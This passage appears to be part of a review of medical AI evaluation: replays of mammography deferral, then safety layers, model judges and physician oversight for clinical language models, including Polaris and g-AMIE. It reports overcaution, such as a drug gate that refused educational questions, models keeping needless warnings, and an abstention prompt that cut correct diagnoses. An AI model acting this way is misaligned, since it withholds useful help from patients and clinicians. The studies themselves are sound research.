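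The replay also covers only one reader, before the consensus conference. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use decision referral, which would save more work than replacing one of them with AI. But if both used the same AI and accepted its normal reports, both would miss a cancer with a low score, and the second reading would no longer be an independent check. Eisemann and colleagues later studied decision referral in routine German screening.

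### How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC, a system from Google and its laboratory DeepMind, also uses an AI's score to decide who handles a case, but takes the clinician's record into account. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an addition to an existing diagnostic AI, which stays unchanged. This is useful because hospitals often can't modify a commercial product. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

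For each past case, CoDoC learns from the AI's score, the clinician's decision, and whether a biopsy or laboratory test found disease. It doesn't use the image itself. Suppose 1,000 women had past scans that scored just below the level at which the AI recommends recall, and 20 of them had cancer. The AI would clear all 1,000, missing the 20 cancers but raising no false alarms. If radiologists had found 12 of the cancers and wrongly recalled 50 healthy women, deferring such scans to radiologists would find 12 more cancers but add 50 false alarms.

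Whether deferring to the clinician is worthwhile depends on λ, a setting that weights sensitivity against specificity. CoDoC compares the clinician with the AI on this weighting at every score and defers wherever the clinician does better. Almost nobody with a score near zero has cancer, so deferring those cases would mostly add false alarms, and CoDoC leaves them to the AI.

Leibig and colleagues had instead searched directly for the thresholds that worked best on past cases. With few cancers to learn from, many pairs of thresholds can look equally good, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing, which pools information from cases with similar scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

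Each cell in the table below gives sensitivity, then specificity. The tuberculosis rows show two of the five commercial systems that Dvijotham and colleagues tested on chest X-rays.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
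| US mammograms, AI from another developer | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

The UK test used scans from 25,856 women with 39 months of follow-up. With double reading as the fallback, CoDoC matched double reading alone on cancer detection and lowered recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms, although CoDoC was not given their ages.

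The US result is less impressive than it looks because the test set contained only about 30 cancers. Detecting one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by about three percentage points. The gain in specificity is much more certain because it is based on thousands of healthy women.

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had a chest X-ray and a genetic test of their sputum, and the genetic test served as the reference standard. The radiologists and the AI systems judged from the X-ray alone who needed the genetic test. All five AI systems were more accurate than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to the radiologists still improved three of the systems, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity.

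CoDoC did not improve on the two most accurate AI systems. For manufacturer 5, it raised specificity but lowered sensitivity, a trade the AI could make alone with a different threshold. To see whether a better deferral rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves and allowing up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. A rule that also used the image might find cases where the radiologist is more reliable, but the score alone could not identify them.

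Before adopting deferral, a hospital could run the same check on its own records, and it may find that deferral offers no benefit. Whether deferral helps remains relevant for tuberculosis, where *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) describes computer reading of chest X-rays as the most widely implemented use of AI.

### Later replays

The AI systems in these two studies are now several years old, but researchers have continued to replay stored scans. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists several of these simulations alongside live studies such as the Swedish MASAI trial. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that replayed 41,469 examinations. Sarah Verboom and her colleagues used half the examinations to set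 thresholds and the other half to test them.

The AI estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. The uncertainty estimate is needed because neural networks are often overconfident. The AI decided a case alone only when the estimated uncertainty was low, which happened in 38% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. The hybrid arrangement produced 23.6 recalls and 6.6 detected cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for ordinary double reading.

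The AI confidently cleared one woman whose cancer had been detected by screening. The first radiologist had also cleared her, and she was recalled only because the second found her scan suspicious and arbitration settled the disagreement in that radiologist's favor. In the hybrid arrangement, no radiologist would have looked at her scan. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions alone, and Verboom suggests it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review those too.

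Kelly and colleagues also used their British mammograms to simulate replacing the second of two readers with AI. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46%, and the number of cancers that at least one reader flagged rose by 18% to 20%. But arbitration readings rose by 60%, because the AI and the human reader disagreed more often than two humans did. The cancer figures are from before arbitration, so they don't show how many of the extra cancers the screening programme would have found.

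### Whether AI and radiologists miss the same cancers

In that replay, the human–AI pair flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers missed, and missed 40 that the two humans flagged, for a net gain of 191. These counts leave out the cancers that both pairs missed.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) provides all four counts for 454 South Korean women who developed cancer in their second breast. Many had ultrasound or other examinations as well as a mammogram, so doctors could find cancers that the mammogram reading missed:

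| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 205 | 38 | 243 |
| Radiologist missed it | 66 | 145 | 211 |
| Total | 271 | 183 | 454 |

The AI and the radiologists both missed the same 145 cancers, compared with about 85 if their misses had been independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.54, compared with 0.10 in the earlier example of a clinician and an AI, although that example included patients without disease and these figures cover only cancers. The AI still found 31% of the cancers that radiologists missed. Together they found 68% of all the cancers, compared with 54% for radiologists alone and 60% for the AI alone. These women were under surveillance after an earlier cancer, so the overlap may be different in ordinary screening.

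AI and human readers also struggled with some of the same lesions in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025). The AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, or 4% of the total, and human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on those lesions.

AI and human readers also missed different kinds of cancer. Of the 95 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), 15 were missed by at least one human first reader and 8 by the AI. Six of the 15 were lobular cancers, which made up only 16% of all cancers in the study. Four of the 15 appeared as an asymmetry or an area of increased density, but none of the AI's misses did. Seven of the AI's 8 misses were masses, and they tended to be small. This fits the finding in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* that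 the AI missed smaller cancers than humans did. Both studies are too small to give reliable rates, but they suggest that AI and humans miss cancers for partly different reasons.

### Cancers that neither party found

A replay can count a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI miss only if someone later discovers it. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had detected, so the two original readers together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The replay left out cancers that both readers had missed, so it couldn't show which of them the AI would have caught and which it would also have missed. The 87.2% sensitivity for a single radiologist is therefore a share of the cancers that double reading found, not of all cancers.

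The problem is worse when researchers treat radiologists' reports as the truth. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) did this for 663,606 women in Moscow in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*. They counted a scan as normal if a radiologist had called it normal, so if an AI had correctly flagged a cancer the radiologist missed, they would have counted that as a false alarm.

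Long follow-up reveals many missed cancers. RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025) describes a case in which radiologists read a 41-year-old woman's screening scan as negative. Ten months later she had a lump, and doctors diagnosed an aggressive cancer. When researchers ran an AI on the old scan, it marked the place where the cancer later appeared.

Radiologists can't see many interval cancers on the earlier screening scans, even on a second look. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the women's scans and none in the other 82. If an AI flagged one of those 82, a radiologist checking the flag would probably see nothing to support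 it.

A correct flag may also be partly luck. Kelly and colleagues' system marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the exact lesion in only 58%. A replay that scores each woman only as recalled or cleared counts all of these flags as successes, even though a radiologist who looked at the wrong spot might dismiss the flag.

### How radiologists respond to the AI's verdict

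Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with the same Google system. They replayed the first two readings for 45,602 women from two London centres, but asked 22 present-day readers to carry out the arbitration. Working in pairs, the readers settled 8,732 cases with the AI's marks in front of them when the AI had been the second reader. The table shows the share of each kind of cancer that at least one initial reader flagged, and the share that remained after arbitration:

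| | Two humans, before | Human and AI, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the AI seemed to greatly improve early detection, but most of that gain disappeared when people decided whether to accept the AI's readings. Overall sensitivity after arbitration was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI reduced reading time by an estimated 40%, even after accounting for the extra arbitration.

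The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to agree. In another 24, they overruled the AI even though it had marked only the cancer. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the AI could not, and they may have been reassured when they saw no change.

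The readers also correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it flagged a healthy woman for recall, and most of the women whose scans they read were healthy. Accepting every AI flag would have found more cancers early, but it would also have caused many more needless recalls.

Even the human decisions in a replay may not match those radiologists would make at another time. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) replayed a Swedish trial of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Recalls rose in most of the simulated arrangements because radiologists in the original trial had recalled more women when using tomosynthesis. Part of that increase seemed to come from inexperience and would probably fade with practice, but it remains in any replay that uses the stored decisions.

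## Testing automated safeguards for language models on stored cases

A hospital can make an AI that reads mammograms more cautious by moving the threshold on its score. A language model instead produces free text that may contain a diagnosis, a dose and many other recommendations, so developers add several automated safety layers that check for different errors. Researchers usually test these layers on stored or invented cases.

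During a routine phone call, an AI system might ask about the medicines of a man who has chronic kidney disease and takes lisinopril for his blood pressure. He mentions taking Advil for headaches. Advil contains ibuprofen, which can harm weak kidneys, especially in combination with lisinopril. The AI should advise him to avoid it and tell his care team, but it might only ask about the dose and move on.

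Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) use similar patients in *Polaris*, which describes an early phone system from the company Hippocratic AI. One language model talks to the patient while specialist models check medicines, laboratory results and other details.

### Limits on scope

The simplest safeguard restricts what the AI may do. Polaris handled only low-risk calls that didn't involve diagnosis, such as medicine reviews and appointment reminders. Similarly, g-AMIE's guardrail agent removes diagnoses and treatment advice during the interview. If the man asked whether his headaches meant a brain tumour, a scope limit could stop the AI from offering a diagnosis. It would not prevent bad advice about the Advil, because the AI is allowed to review medicines.

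A safeguard that is too broad blocks useful answers. *MDIA* (2026) describes a multi-model system with a gate that checks drugs against the patient's condition before the system writes a document. In one example, a user asks the system to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea in a patient with a fever. Loperamide can be dangerous in infectious diarrhoea, so the gate adds a warning in the leaflet's language or refuses the request. When the developers applied the gate to every kind of task, the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its benchmark score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a test on 50 samples.

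### Retrieval of guidelines

Retrieval finds relevant text, such as a guideline or a hospital policy, and gives it to the model before it answers. In Polaris, a detector checks whether the patient has asked about hospital policy and simplifies the question. A search program then returns the three passages closest in meaning to it. A similar search of kidney guidelines could lead the AI to warn the man about ibuprofen, but only if the detector flagged his remark as needing a search.

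Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark provides the broadest comparison of systems with and without retrieval. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice. Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and their scores fell less on the variants. Retrieval may not fully explain these results, since the clinical tools also come with carefully written medical instructions.

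A model can also overlook information already in its prompt. *RxEval* (2026) examined 137 cases in which a model chose a drug listed in the patient's allergy record. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt prevented the error in 117 of them. The models could apparently interpret the allergy list but missed it in a long record. A model could miss a retrieved guideline in the same way.

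### Fixed rules for allergies and interactions

A fixed rule against giving ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease raises an alert every time the record lists both. But if a patient buys Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, without a prescription and mentions it on the phone, the rule can't work until a person or a program adds the drug to the record. Fixed rules also miss any danger that nobody has written a rule for.

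The main drawback of automated safeguards is needless alerts. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared two prescription checkers on 100 real inpatient records. One was a hospital's rule-based system, which doctors and pharmacists had maintained for over 20 years. The other combined a language model with retrieved medical knowledge. The rule-based system had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a positive predictive value of 52.1%, compared with 70.3% and 74.3% for the language model system. At these rates, for every 100 prescription errors, the rule-based system would find 68 and raise 62 false alerts, while the language model system would find 70 and raise 24. With only 100 records, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the drop in false alerts is much larger.

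Language models can also give unnecessary warnings. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models drop a warning when the patient's details make it irrelevant. Under one rule, doctors should reduce the dose of tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults with very poor kidney function. For a patient to whom the rule did not apply, one medical model first reached the correct answer, then went back to a general caution about tramadol and recommended a lower dose. Models often kept warnings even after stating that the reason for them was absent, and models trained for medicine were not consistently better. When a warning depends on a number, such as a kidney test result, a fixed rule is probably safer than a language model.

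### A second model and teams of models

In Polaris, the specialist medication model might recognise that ibuprofen is unsafe for this patient even if the main model does not. Mukherjee and colleagues tested such tasks with scripted cases. The table shows the share of correct responses:

| Task | GPT-4 | Polaris | Human nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a non-prescription drug that is unsafe for the patient's condition | 56% | 89% | 46% |
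| Spot an excessive dose of a non-prescription drug | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Check a reported dose against the prescription | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Judge whether a laboratory result is normal | 78% | 96% | 94% |

The comparison changes the main model, its training and the safety layers at once, so it can't show how much the specialists added. The company ran the tests itself, and GPT-4 has long been out of date. Polaris had no advantage in checking prescribed doses, where GPT-4 already did well.

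A second model also introduces problems. Some of Polaris's specialist models finish only after the main model has replied, so a patient might hear reassurance first and a warning one turn later. Specialist models can also distract the main model with false alarms or give it conflicting instructions. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), Polaris now has more than thirty supervising models and can pause to verify its reasoning before a sensitive action. Pausing should reduce late warnings but makes the patient wait.

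Wu and colleagues compared single models with three kinds of team. In self-review, a model revises its own answer. In a chain, a second model revises the first model's answer. In a parallel team, one model combines several independent answers. In one case that shows what a reviewer might catch, a woman with melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious repeat infusion reasonable, while GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

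Teams of models helped when a strong model did the final review, but some combinations did worse than a single model. Review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review on a severity-weighted measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The choice of final reviewer made a larger difference. A hospital that adds a weak reviewer to a strong model may therefore make its advice worse.

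Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because voting mostly removes errors on easy cases. Take the earlier example of readers who err on 5% of easy patients and half of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 9.5%. If three such models voted, the majority would be wrong for 5.7% of patients, compared with 2.5% if their errors were independent across all patients.

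Discussion between models may help more than voting, because one model can identify what another has left out. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared 12 single models with three councils on 100 eye cases. Each council had four models, including a chair. The councils reasoned better than the single models. A council needs several model runs for each answer, which is easier to accept for a written consultation than for a phone call.

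### Abstention and escalation

When the information is insufficient or the danger is high, the AI can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Polaris uses three models for this. The first checks for worrying symptoms at every turn of the conversation, and must distinguish actual neck pain from a complaint that work is "a pain in the neck". The second tracks whether the patient has answered the follow-up questions, and the third decides whether to transfer the call to a nurse. In one test, a patient reported taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an antihistamine, when the recommended daily maximum was 75 mg. Polaris moved to transfer the call, while GPT-4 gave general advice and then changed the subject to blood sugar.

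*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of abstention. Four models answered the same 1,200 questions in total, with and without a safeguard instructing them to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it was not. A separate model checked the answers for unsafe overconfidence, defined as giving a firm answer on insufficient evidence without acknowledging uncertainty or requesting the missing information.

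With the safeguard, the rate of unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The safeguard made 348 unsafe answers safe and 52 safe answers unsafe. The share of answers recommending potentially harmful treatment also fell, from 13.2% to 3.3%.

However, on complete cases that the models should have been able to solve, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The cost differed greatly between models:

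| Model | Unsafe overconfidence without safeguard | With safeguard | Change in correct diagnoses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 |

The same few lines of text did little harm to GPT-5.5's diagnoses but made Gemini 3.5 Flash almost useless for diagnosis. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the test whenever it changed models. Another model scored the diagnoses, and no clinician has checked those scores.

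To find out why the safeguard worked, Afrasyab also tried the same headings with different instructions. The headings alone lowered the overconfidence rate by 9.0 percentage points, and the instruction to abstain lowered it by another 14.8. When the model was told to give a firm answer under the same headings, the rate rose to 79.8%. So listing the missing evidence helps somewhat, but the instructions must also allow the model to abstain.

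### Unsafe decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis

These tests mostly score a single answer or a short exchange, but a hospital patient depends on a series of decisions. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* introduced ClinTraj, a method that replays a whole case in stages. The paper covers 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 American ones from the MIMIC-IV database, and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT collection.

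At each stage, the AI receives only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, never the real doctors' opinions. It has to give likely diagnoses, recommended tests and treatments, and where the patient should go next. One system's path through one case is called a trajectory.

Raters score each part of a decision on two scales. Clinical validity runs from 2 (acceptable) through 1 (suboptimal but defensible) to 0 (unacceptable). Potential harm runs from 0 (none) through 1 (mild) and 2 (moderate) to 3 (severe, such as a credible risk of death or permanent disability). The whole decision gets the score of its worst part, and it counts as potentially unsafe if its harm score is 2 or 3. The scales are separate because an unjustified blood test can be unacceptable but almost harmless, and a defensible treatment may still carry real risk.

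A language model rated every decision. For a sample of 300 of the 1,289 trajectories, three people with clinical backgrounds also rated each decision, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The researchers then weighted these human ratings to represent all the trajectories. The table covers only trajectories that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis:

| Included at least one decision that was | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | Teaching cases |
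|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially unsafe | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| Clinically unacceptable | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 55.2% runs from about 43% to 67%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital trajectories, made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, such as giving an antiplatelet drug on the first day after admission. A rule that checks prescriptions for interactions would not catch this omission, because it only checks drugs that have been prescribed.

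Nobody acted on these decisions, so the figures describe potential harm. Long admissions also give an AI more chances to make mistakes, although 40.5% of the hospital trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis contained an unsafe decision within the first two intermediate stages. The raters were told to judge only by the evidence available at the time, but they knew the final diagnosis, which can make an omission look more obvious than it was. The study reports no comparable figure for the hospital's own doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would have made fewer unsafe decisions.

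The researchers also tested teams in which one model plays three specialists, a critic and a lead physician. According to the model judge, the share of Gemma-3-27B's trajectories with an unsafe decision fell from 73.1% to 46.3% with the team on the teaching cases, but only from 92.7% to 89.6% on the hospital cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was higher with the team (52.1%) than without it (44.8%). The teams handled only half of the cases, so part of these differences may come from which cases they were given.

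### What happens after a correction

A reviewer that spots an error still has to get it fixed. To test this, the researchers stopped trajectories at the first apparent error and let the same AI continue with different feedback. A bare rejection told it only to reconsider. A specific correction named the problem, gave the right action and explained why. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the AI had received:

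| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Specific correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection was hardly better than no feedback. For every 100 errors, a specific correction fixed about 49 more than a bare rejection and led to a new unsafe problem in about 10 more cases. On these counts, the specific correction was clearly worthwhile, although a new problem may be worse than the original error. Only 39.6% of the errors ended in a safe recovery, meaning that the AI fixed the error, made a defensible next decision and introduced no new unsafe problem.

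The clinicians found that only 9% of the corrections carried a risk of their own, so most new problems did not come from bad corrections. The researchers suggest that the AI sometimes kept following a correction after new results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a specific correction and 13% after a bare rejection. A safety net should therefore check the next few decisions after a correction as well as the corrected one.

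The original error detection was also unreliable, as human raters confirmed only 84 of the 150 errors the model judge had flagged. The benefit of specific feedback was similar among those 84, but in practice a reviewer like this would often ask the AI to change a decision that had been fine.

### How far model judges agree with physicians

A model that judges safety can serve as a safety layer or as a researcher's measuring tool, and its mistakes matter in both roles. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models as judges. The models' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied greatly by task. Only five of the 54 studies on clinical decision support focused on safety and quality. The review also lists known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, for fluent but weak reasoning, and for text from related models.

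Automated judges do best when the question is narrow. Wu and colleagues' automated grader only checks which of the rated actions an answer contains. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance like the scale used for the Penda notes, compared with 0.78 between physicians. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model judge and trained annotators gave the same label to 95% of 3,864 specific checklist items.

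In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, the model judge agreed with clinicians less about safety than about diagnosis, with a kappa of 0.21 for whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.54 for the final diagnosis. The judge rated 50.0% of decisions unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. These figures imply that in 1,000 decisions, the judge would flag about 170 of the 235 that clinicians considered unsafe, miss the other 65, and flag about 330 that clinicians considered safe. If used as a live safety check, it would have a sensitivity of about 72%, and about two-thirds of its alerts would be false.

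Afrasyab's judge also called answers unsafe more often than physicians did. In one set of 120 answers, it called 44% unsafe, while the majority of three physicians called 6.7% unsafe. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers from the main experiment, the safeguard's benefit fell from 24.7 to 13.1 percentage points. Physicians also reviewed answers that the original judge had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe. Two of them agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could assess. The third physician's ratings were excluded because they looked copied from a template. The safeguard probably reduces overconfidence, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

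Model judges can be more lenient or stricter than clinicians. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of models gave lower safety scores than clinicians did. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model judge is cautious, and it can't correct for the difference by adjusting scores by a standard amount.

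Physicians are also an imperfect standard. The two independent clinicians in the missing-information study had a kappa of only 0.47. When the ten annotators for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* all rated the same 50 decisions, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16 on a similar scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a model jury and a second human panel with the original expert panel. The correlation with the original panel's safety scores was 0.52 for the jury and 0.50 for the second panel. A judge's low agreement with one physician may therefore be due as much to the question being hard to agree on as to the judge's errors.

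More precise questions sometimes help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) split the safety of replies to people with psychosis into seven questions, such as whether the reply supports a delusion. Three model judges' agreement with the human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual questions. A developer could use such results to automate only the questions a judge answers reliably and leave the rest to clinicians.

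## Simulated consultations in which AI takes the history and a physician decides

In most of these tests, the AI received the facts of the case in writing. An AI that interviews patients has to obtain those facts itself, and omitting a question can do as much harm as reaching a wrong conclusion. Researchers need someone to answer the AI's questions when they test such a system, so they have borrowed a method from medical schools.

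In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), trainees see a series of actors who play patients from a script, and examiners score what the trainees ask, conclude and recommend. Like other simulations, an OSCE is a suitable way to test an AI that is not yet safe to try on real patients.

Vedadi and colleagues used an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to test g-AMIE, a Google system whose drafts a physician reviews before the patient receives a diagnosis. They call this asynchronous oversight because the physician reads the case after the interview instead of watching it live. By contrast, a general practitioner at the telehealth company Alan has to rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, which limits how many patients Mo can talk to at once.

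### The four parts of g-AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. The July 2025 version, g-AMIE (the "g" stands for "guardrailed"), has three AI agents, all built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an interface for the physician.

The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text, updating a summary of the case before each reply. It starts by taking a broad history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it asks questions that could distinguish between those diagnoses. It ends by giving the patient a summary, inviting corrections and questions, and explaining that a physician will review the case.

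When the guardrail agent finds individual medical advice in a reply, it has up to three attempts to rewrite it. To develop the agent, the researchers had three medical students label 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations. The agent classified 96% of them correctly, excluding 11 it had received as examples. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers had tuned the agent's instructions on the same conversations. The students agreed on only 80% of the turns, so it is often unclear what counts as advice.

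The note agent then writes up the case in the standard SOAP format. It starts with the subjective section, which holds what the patient reported, and the objective section, which holds measurements such as blood pressure. It uses these to write the assessment, which lists likely diagnoses with reasons, and the plan, which sets out tests, treatment and follow-up. Finally, it drafts a message to the patient. An early mistake can therefore carry through to the diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

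The physician works in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with 10 outpatient physicians. The physician can edit everything in it except the transcript before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

### One consultation from interview to approval

In one scenario, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with a stomach ulcer. She told g-AMIE that she had a burning pain after meals and had vomited twice in the past week. When asked, she said she had lost 2 or 3 kg, her father had had stomach ulcers, and she took ibuprofen for headaches.

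When g-AMIE summarised the conversation and asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of stomach bleeding that g-AMIE had not asked about. When she then asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry but said that it couldn't discuss possible diagnoses and that a doctor would review her case.

The draft note ranked peptic ulcer first and also listed stomach cancer. The plan included an urgent endoscopy, an acid-reducing drug and a specialist referral. The overseeing physician edited the message and approved it. The most important addition was a warning to go to hospital without waiting for the endoscopy if the vomiting returned, especially with blood or severe pain.

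The physician's review improved the message, but the message still didn't advise Amy to avoid ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. It advised her only to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol. When a nurse practitioner or physician assistant interviewed the same character, the resulting plan advised her to avoid this type of painkiller. That clinician had also asked directly about blood and requested her pulse and blood pressure.

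### The randomised comparison

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with 20 primary care physicians, who had a median of 4.5 years' experience, and with a second group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. In the United States, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat many conditions, often with some physician oversight. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice during the interview. They wrote their own notes and draft messages.

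Actors played each of the 60 scenarios three times, once for each group. Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, acted as overseers, and 19 more scored the results. The overseers and raters were not told who had conducted each interview, although they may have been able to recognize g-AMIE by its much longer notes.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
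|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

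A guardrail violation matters because the advice reaches the patient before a physician has checked it. Raters judged that g-AMIE had definitely given individual advice in none of its interviews, compared with 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% of those by physicians. In one of g-AMIE's doubtful cases, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which poses little danger. One physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on order, before the overseer had seen the plan. Only one rater judged each interview, so small differences in these rates mean little.

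The warning signs came from a checklist of ten for each scenario. Even a good clinician would not ask about all ten, so 64% is a better score than it sounds. g-AMIE also scored higher than both groups on every rating of history-taking, including those covering the patient's medicines and past illnesses.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind g-AMIE, scored the diagnosis and next-step rows. This could have biased the scores, but the model only had to check whether the drafts contained specific items from an answer key. Human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. All three groups omitted most of the recommended next steps from their plans and often failed to recommend more urgent care when a patient needed it.

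### Edits and review time

The overseers sent g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios but often edited the draft first. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of its plans and 45% of its messages, about as often as for the clinicians' drafts. Many edits added a missing test or recommended more urgent care. Others shortened g-AMIE's notes or removed invented details. The rate of invented details was 12.5%, no higher than the rate at which the clinicians misremembered what the patient had told them.

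Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing a clinician's, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. It still took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on a whole text consultation in an earlier study of AMIE. This is only a rough estimate of the time saved, because it compares two separate studies and leaves out the follow-up consultations that some patients would need.

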